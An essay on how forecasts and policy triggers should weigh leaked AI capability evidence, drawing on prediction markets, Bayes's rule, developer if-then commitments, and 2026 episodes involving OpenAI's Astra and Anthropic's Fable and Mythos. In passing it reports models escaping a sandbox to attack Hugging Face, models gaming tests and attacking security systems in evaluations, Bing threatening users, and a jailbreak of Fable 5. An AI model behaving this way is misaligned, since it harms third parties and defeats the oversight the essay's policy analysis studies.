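# How Forecasts and Policy Triggers Should Treat Early, Leaked Evidence of AI Capabilities

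## What leaked capability evidence is and what it can set off

Capability evidence is any information that bears on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, from a test score to an employee's description of a demonstration. Developers test their models for some time before release, and news of the findings often gets out first. Such news is a leak when it becomes public, by accident or on purpose, without the full, official release of the results behind it. Forecasters then have to decide how far to change their estimates, and companies and governments have to decide whether the news justifies starting safety measures.

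In a hypothetical case, a table of test scores appears on a web forum one morning, under the name of a model that a large developer has not released. According to one row, the model broke into well-defended computer networks without human help. On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if independent testers find this capability by the end of the year rises from 10 cents to 50 cents within the hour. The developer declines to comment. An official who advises her government on AI risks must decide by evening whether to warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, demand an explanation from the developer, or wait until somebody has tested the model. She doesn't know who made the table, whether rows were removed from it, or whether the scores came from a real model. The price rise may not be a second piece of evidence, because the traders may have been reacting to the same table.

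### Who chooses what the public sees

Someone selected the evidence the official is looking at, meaning that it reached the public because of what it shows while other results stayed hidden. Who does the selecting depends on the kind of early news.

The least deliberate kind of leak is the accidental exposure of documents, such as a draft announcement on a badly configured server or a model's name in published code. Nobody released the material to persuade anyone, but it is still not a random sample, because the company wrote its draft for customers and whoever finds the files decides which pages to pass on. In an insider's account, the insider chooses what to disclose. Employees know things that no table contains, such as how many attempts a success took. But each of them sees only part of the work, and people who talk to reporters usually have a reason, such as alarm or a grievance.

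A leaked score table has been selected twice. Someone at the company decided which tests to include and under what settings to run them, and later someone else decided to leak this table rather than a less striking one. When a company announces results, it does all the selecting itself, though the results need not be flattering. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. This was a warning, but OpenAI still decided what to publish and when.

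Some leaks are fabrications, in which the forger has no real results to hide and chooses every detail. A false score table takes a few minutes to make, and a competent forger will pick numbers that readers already half expect.

None of this is confirmation, which is a test or check by someone independent of the source, with enough detail for others to judge the claim. Ten newspapers repeating the same table do not confirm it. A company's admission that the table is genuine does not quite confirm it either, because the admission rules out forgery but does not show whether the tests measured what their names suggest.

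### What the price means

The market in the invented case is an aggregator, a mechanism that turns many people's judgments into one number. It does so by way of money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when the price of an all-or-nothing contract deserves to be read as a probability. In their simplest model a trader has wealth *y* and believes that the event has probability *q*, while the contract costs π. If she values each extra dollar in inverse proportion to what she already owns, she will buy

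*y* (*q* − π) / [π (1 − π)]

contracts, and will sell when the figure is negative. Purchases must equal sales, and that happens only when π is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Take one trader with $3,000 who puts the event at 80%, and three with $1,000 each who put it at 20%. The price settles at 50 cents, although the plain average of the four opinions is 35%.

Other attitudes to risk make the price differ from the average belief, though usually not by much. When beliefs were moderately spread out, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap was typically within a percentage point. It was widest for prices close to $1 or close to zero, where contracts on rare and dangerous capabilities are likely to trade. Wolfers and Zitzewitz were responding to the economist Charles Manski, whose objection in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) relies on more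 extreme traders, who are indifferent to risk and therefore stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. If these traders have equal budgets, a price of 33 cents shows only that a third of them think the event is more than 33% likely. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 11% to about 55%.

Prices in real markets can also mislead when one trader dominates or when few people trade. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined every transaction in the betting exchange Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election. One trader had placed more than a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney to win. On Election Day, this trader's large standing orders kept Intrade's prices nearly unchanged for several hours while prices on a competing exchange moved sharply. The market still forecast well, but it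 had over $230 million in wagers. Contracts on AI can attract far less trading. Orrery's *Will Google have the top AI model at the end of June* listed contracts on which company would lead a public chatbot ranking. The contract for an unnamed "Company G" stood at 50 cents with no money traded, so its price didn't reflect any trader's judgment.

Another limit is that a contract pays according to its wording, which is only a proxy for the capability people care about. Under the same listing, if two models tied for the top score when the market checked the ranking, the company whose name came first alphabetically would win. Similarly, the official's contract pays if testers find the capability by December, but they may miss it even if it exists.

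On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, users enter probabilities instead of trading. Metaculus publishes the median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. In the site's example, two people at 80% and 60% produce a community figure of 70%, which drops to 60% when a third person enters 20%. It would still be 60% if the third person had entered 1%. Users therefore can't gain much influence by having more money or making more extreme forecasts, but a lone forecaster who is right about a leak will also hardly move the figure. Metaculus hides the community figure for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones, but it can't hide a leak, which may anchor everyone at once.

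Share prices also pool judgments through trading, but about the profits a company will make over many years. A developer's shares may rise on a leaked table because investors believe it, or because they expect customers or other investors to believe it, so nobody can infer the probability of a capability directly from the share price.

### How far a leak should move an estimate

Bayes's rule gives the standard answer, and it is simplest with odds in place of probabilities. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

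posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a forecaster would have given the claim before the news, and the posterior odds are the odds the forecaster should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a table like this one had a 45% chance of surfacing if the claim were true and a 5% chance if it were false, since people forge tables and companies run misleading tests. The likelihood ratio is then 9. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) by 9 gives posterior odds of 9 to 9 (50%).

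The invented market moved by that much, so its traders collectively behaved as though the ratio were 9. The 45 and the 5 are judgments about leakers, forgers and companies, and the arithmetic can't show whether they are right. If the leaker picked the most striking of many results, the ratio would fall towards 1, and at 1 the table would not be evidence either way.

The starting point matters as much as the ratio. If the official had started at 1%, the same table should have raised her estimate to only about 8%. If she accepts the market's 50% and then multiplies the odds by 9 again because she has also seen the table, she counts the same evidence twice and reaches 90%. The price move mostly reflects the table, so it is new evidence only to the extent that some traders knew something she didn't.

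### Triggers

Since a probability does not determine what to do, people can decide in advance by setting a trigger, a rule under which a stated finding sets off a stated action. AI developers have adopted many such rules, called if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. In the paper's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Karnofsky favors such rules because people who disagree about when the capability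 will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research group that first proposed such policies, found that twelve companies had published one and that nine of the twelve defined capability thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open new ones. Companies differ over how much proof they require that a model has crossed a threshold. Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" a crossing. OpenAI's announcement about Astra used a "cannot rule out" standard, under which safeguards apply once tests fail to exclude a dangerous capability, even without proof that the model has it. The same ambiguous results could therefore trigger safeguards under OpenAI's standard but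 not under Amazon's. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) complain in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

An "if" can even concern models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI's own contribution. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10, 2026 filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold because of what it expects from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The "then" has also loosened. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself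 from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

A leak affects these thresholds mostly indirectly. Developers set them against the results of evaluations, and a developer whose real results have leaked learns nothing from the leak. If the results met the "if", the trigger should already have gone off. Outsiders, however, learn that they have reason to ask whether it did. The official in the invented case has no rule of her own that names leaks, so she must improvise, and the measures open to governments and companies vary enormously in the effort and disruption they involve. A telephone call to the developer takes almost no effort. At the other end, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing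 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Ways of going wrong

A false alarm occurs when a trigger goes off although the capability is absent, and a missed detection occurs when the capability is present but the trigger does not go off. Karnofsky describes how testing can lead to either error. A model may appear to have a dangerous skill because it memorized similar tasks during training, or may appear to lack one that it would display with different prompts, further training or better tools.

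He also describes a deliberate bias towards the first error. Developers can build in a buffer, so that the "then" begins when tests suggest the capability is fairly near. Such a trigger will go off early, as a fuel light comes on before the tank is empty. Judged strictly, each early warning is a false alarm, even though the rule has worked as intended.

Latency is the time between a model acquiring a capability and the response to it, so some of it has already passed by the time a score table leaks. Waiting for better evidence adds more. In explaining why it had rewritten its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. This made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests alone were not enough to establish that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results remained ambiguous, and such studies take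 so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

For evidence of a given quality, lowering the bar reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Better evidence reduces both errors, but gathering it takes work and time.

### Four answers

The official could act at once if she believes a dangerous capability could do harm before anyone confirms it. She could wait for confirmation if she believes early claims are too easy to select or forge to justify burdensome measures. She could respond in stages, taking light, reversible steps now and keeping the more burdensome ones for stronger evidence. Or her government could require developers to disclose their results, so that leaks matter less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favors many of the measures this would need, including third-party evaluations and protection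 for whistleblowers.

The choice among them depends on four questions. How much can we learn from a result that someone picked for its effect? Do markets and forecasters overreact to early news and then, on average, move partly back? How have early claims about AI capabilities turned out? How harmful is a false alarm compared with a delay?

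## The case for acting before a capability is confirmed

An official can warn hospitals on the basis of an unverified score table without believing the table. She can argue that AI capabilities grow quickly, that tests lag behind them, and that a dangerous capability can cause irreversible harm. If she is right, a rule that requires proof will tend to trigger action only after the damage is done, and it is worth tolerating some unnecessary warnings to avoid that.

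There is good evidence that AI capabilities are growing fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks models can reliably finish on their own has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. At the current pace, the newest models could handle tasks four times as long at the end of an eight-month laboratory trial as at the start. Long software tasks are not dangerous in themselves, and models may improve more slowly at guiding work with viruses, but hacking is largely software work.

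Tests can miss a dangerous capability, which supports acting early, but they can also overstate what a model can do, which does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which good test results often overstate a model's practical usefulness.

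Some harm cannot be reversed. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Waiting for a test can also be risky, because testing a model requires running it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate them from other systems, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later.

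### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues offer the closest thing to an official statement of the problem, in a report guided by over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. They call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma alone is not a reason to prefer either course.

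The dilemma justifies early action only if the mistakes of acting early are easier to undo than the mistakes of waiting, which they often are. An official can withdraw a warning next week, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Some early measures, however, become entrenched. A licensing scheme that a government sets up during a scare will acquire staff, a budget and defenders, and it may well survive the discovery that the scare was baseless. The argument therefore supports issuing a warning much more strongly than creating a new agency.

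### The "cannot rule out" standard

Some developers have built this preference for early action into their triggers by using a "cannot rule out" standard. The developer specifies a capability it is worried about, then looks for evidence that the model falls short of it. If the model clearly fails at tasks that anything with the capability could do, the developer has ruled the capability out and carries on as before. Otherwise, safeguards apply at once while the developer runs harder and slower tests. It can lift the safeguards if those tests show that the capability is absent.

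A developer can require safeguards until a capability is ruled out, or only once it is proven. Suppose the developer considers a capability ruled out when its probability is below 5% and proven when it is above 95%. The two rules differ only between those thresholds. At 40%, for example, the first rule requires safeguards and the second does not. Early in testing, most of the interesting cases will fall in this range.

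In practice, the boundary is rarely a number. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the company that its latest biology results did not cross the next threshold, but complains that nobody had explained what result would have. He says such marginal judgments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most turn out well.

The standard also depends on tests that a model without the capability would fail. Once every strong model passes the quick tests, as happened with Anthropic's biology tests, a pass no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the trigger goes off for each new model whether or not it has the capability.

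This standard is hard to apply to a leak. A developer can keep testing until it can exclude a capability, but a government official with a leaked table cannot exclude anything. If she followed the developer's rule, almost any rumor would require her to act. She needs a minimum probability for acting, even if it is a low one.

Anthropic first used the standard to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out the need, as it had done for earlier models. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 for similar reasons. In its *System Card* (2026) for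 Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic went further and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Because Mythos 5.1 is a far stronger model, that judgment does not settle whether the concern about Opus 4 was correct.

### Astra

OpenAI responded to the alarm over Astra on August 7, 2026. After a few days of internal evaluations, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models no higher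 than High, the level below.

OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official confirming that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

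OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes more fully what stopped. For two weeks the company halted reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new requirements, though a significant number of other jobs were still waiting. OpenAI slowed the model's development considerably but did not stop it.

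It is harder to say how much of this the August 7 finding caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the two-week pause as following the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part. The dates fit this second account better. OpenAI was already describing the two weeks in the past tense on August 18. If they were over by then, they began by August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios also reported that, earlier in the week of the announcement, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

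Meanwhile, in OpenAI's continued testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Possible contamination made the score less informative, because people write about known flaws online and the answers may have been in Astra's training data. So OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. On this set, Astra ran code of its own choosing much more often than the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less output. It also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in V8 and used them in an attack, which memorization cannot easily explain because no answers had been published.

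In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI was confirming its own suspicion. It ran the evaluation itself and did not name the experts. Outsiders can check part of the result, because OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, who will know whether the flaws are real.

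OpenAI planned to release Astra soon afterward but to restrict its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Forlini said the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and that more defenders would get access later. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more requests from everyone else. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These refusals also obstruct defenders. When Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face against the July attack, it turned to an open Chinese model.

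### What the 25 days gained

Under a rule that required proof, the safeguards tied to the Critical level would have started on September 1 at the earliest. The "cannot rule out" standard brought them forward by 25 days, although OpenAI already required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluations. The August 7 finding extended monitoring to all other uses of Astra with tools, presumably including employees' everyday work, and applied the strictest security requirements to every job involving the model. The public had no access to Astra in August, so the benefit of acting earlier was protection against theft and against accidents inside the company.

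Nobody has reported an accident that these measures prevented. In a later test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. If Astra behaved as well in August, the extra safeguards had nothing to stop. They were still worth having because OpenAI could not have known then how Astra would behave. The announcement also gave governments and security teams 25 days' notice, though it did not identify a specific flaw for them to fix.

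One correct alarm does not show the trigger's false-alarm rate, which is the proportion of models without the capability that set it off anyway. Astra has the capability, so it does not count toward that rate. One correct alarm is also weak evidence about what share of all alarms are correct. If only one in five were correct, the first one checked would still have a 20% chance of being correct.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, so the trigger doesn't go off for every strong model. But Sol was among the models that attacked Hugging Face, and a critic could reasonably ask whether the trigger should have gone off for it. To estimate the false alarm rate, developers would have to go back to the models they could not clear and find out which lacked the capability. They have little reason to do that once the safeguards are working and a stronger model has replaced the old one.

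### A threshold met by expectation

If results always arrive late, a company can act on the results it expects. Anthropic did this in November 2026 when it declared its threshold for AI research met, as the "observe or expect" wording of its policy allowed. The threshold is met if the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate, or if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

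Zinner explains that the baseline consists of the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The trend must reach a doubling and also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The words "or expect" are there because benchmark scores measure research that is already finished. By the time the scores show a doubling, the company may have been working at the faster pace for months.

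Anthropic announced its decision in the filing for its planned public share offering. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage. On October 26 the company warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. The filing does not name a future model or give a size or date for the expected acceleration.

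Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 a day before the last of these versions. In the system card, which reports a developer's safety tests, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026), which tested the model before release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The card and the filing are compatible, since a company can expect next year's models to double its pace without believing that this year's model has done so.

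Mowshowitz nevertheless objected to the card's decision. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Those figures neither prove a doubling nor rule one out, so whether they meet the threshold depends on the standard of proof. Anthropic could have reached the same result in November by applying a "cannot rule out" standard to the present, without relying on forecasts that outsiders have not seen.

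### Can a company choose its moment?

A company that judges its own unpublished evidence may declare a threshold crossed early or late, whichever suits it, and in 2026 few people could overrule it. Chan and Huamani (2026) observed in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

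A company can postpone extra duties and awkward questions by being late to declare that a capability threshold has been met. In its September 1 system card, Anthropic described the ability of Mythos 5.1 to accelerate the company's research as "in line with current trends", ten weeks before it declared the threshold met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) lends some support to the suspicion that this declaration was late, since it found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. But most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not. The record is consistent with a late declaration but does not show that one occurred.

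A company can also have commercial reasons to announce a capability early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as presenting self-improving AI as the core of the business plan, so announcing that research is about to double in speed could please investors as well as alarm them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE had already suspected a commercial motive when Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, because a freeze would help it keep its lead.

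Yet if Anthropic had wanted publicity, it would probably have made a separate announcement, and Zinner found none in its newsroom or on its policy page. A more ordinary explanation is that American securities law makes companies liable for leaving important facts out of a prospectus. Their lawyers therefore have good reason to disclose a threshold as soon as it looks close, whatever the researchers think of the evidence.

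The more a company gives up by making a declaration, the more reason outsiders have to take it seriously. The plans Anthropic attached to its threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats in those records, and testing its models and safeguards more thoroughly. These steps take effort, but a company might well take most of them anyway, so outsiders learn little from its willingness to accept them. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic had tied it to the threshold.

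OpenAI gave up more in response to its alarm. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and some Astra work was paused for weeks. It is hard to believe that OpenAI would have accepted this delay for the publicity, although calling a model critically capable is good advertising for a company that sells AI for defending against hackers.

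Companies also control the rules they apply, so a developer that dislikes what its trigger requires can rewrite it. In February 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, arguing that pausing while other developers pressed ahead could make the world less safe. Eleven days after the Astra finding, OpenAI announced that it would revise its own framework. There were good reasons for a revision, since most of that document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

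This objection doesn't give a developer a reason to wait before protecting its own model. If OpenAI had been wrong about Astra, it would have borne most of the consequences itself. The objection matters more when a government or a forecaster treats a company's declaration as evidence. OpenAI eventually provided evidence that others could check, in the form of two software flaws. Anthropic could similarly publish its forecasts with numbers and dates, so that others could later check whether the doubling happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omitted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative because Anthropic had redacted it.

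## The case for waiting until a capability is confirmed

A government that acts on unpublished evidence has to trust its source, whether that is the developer or a leaker. It can avoid this by waiting for confirmation before it restricts anything.

Early claims about AI have often been wrong or inflated, but there would be some reason to wait even if most were right. If officials act on unconfirmed reports, anyone who can produce an alarming one gains some control over policy. A rival company or an employee with a grievance could delay a release without lying, by passing on only the worst test result. The developer could not properly contest the restriction without seeing the evidence. Its customers would lose a product without being told why, and voters could not tell whether officials had acted out of caution or to punish a company they disliked.

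### Evidence-based AI policy

*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues, is the best-known statement of this view. They wrote that the evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Otherwise a major law may do more harm than good because its drafters did not understand the danger it was meant to reduce. An order to withdraw a product is plausibly highly committal too, unlike a telephone call to a developer.

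The article appeared in September 2024, the same month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI models. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, observed that many people then calling for evidence-based policy opposed the bill and doubted that AI would ever cause a catastrophe. They treated the demand for evidence as a reason not to act yet.

Bommasani has asked for more than that. He was a lead writer of the report on AI policy that Newsom requested the same month. In it, he and his colleagues count simulations, adversarial testing, predictions and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", which produces information that governments can use later. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) announced a fuller statement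 by 20 scholars in the journal *Science*. The scholars want governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. On this view, an official with a leaked score table should wait to issue orders but press hard for the results behind it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to the 2024 article by arguing that requiring strong evidence can make that evidence harder to get. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents may be used in court. Other risks leave no record until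 it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during a launch.

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list.

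Casper and colleagues' own proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. They grant that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence and the worst they usually do is create unnecessary paperwork.

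By 2025, both sides wanted developers to reveal more, and their remaining disagreement was about severe threats for which the evidence is still thin. The history of tobacco is a good argument against waiting indefinitely, but a weaker one against waiting ten days for testers to repeat a leaked result, provided they are actually running the test and the official has set a date for her decision.

### The order against Anthropic

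In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models based on a report the public had not seen. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got around those safeguards.

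*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next. Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

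On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within five hours of receiving the letter.

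Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The technique in the report was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and this had turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

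Anthropic was defending its own product, but an outside expert who read Amazon's report at the company's request agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on a June 26 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the terms. Over 100 organizations were approved, all of them American companies or federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned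 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers did not share the alarm that led to the order.

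### The request to OpenAI

The second intervention came before a release, and it began with OpenAI showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do, not with a third party's report. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

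The results of OpenAI's own tests were more modest. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and some of the components of an attack, but had not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI agreed to the request anyway, but objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

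It is unclear whether OpenAI could have refused. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official on the general release: "No such permission is required or granted." But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and he had told his staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government was "approving access customer by customer".

### Discretion and its defenders

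Critics objected most to the lack of any settled rule. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that barred mandatory licensing of AI models and told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme instead. Fortune (2026) reported that companies could give the government up to 30 days' early access under the scheme. Ten days later a Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to get a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the letter nor the reason for it. Commerce had regularly used such letters to control chip exports to China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

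In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, investors and executives said they wanted rules rather than case-by-case decisions about access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, supported clear regulation but found it hard to build "when there's a moving target". Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that restricting the best American models could undermine the president's AI strategy.

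Officials replied that they had tried persuasion before using the law. "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," one told Politico, in remarks reprinted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied this to Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and said that nobody had shown Anthropic any details. Sacks's stronger argument, reported in Newswav's *US Govt’s export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*, was that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a way around the safeguards as not serious.

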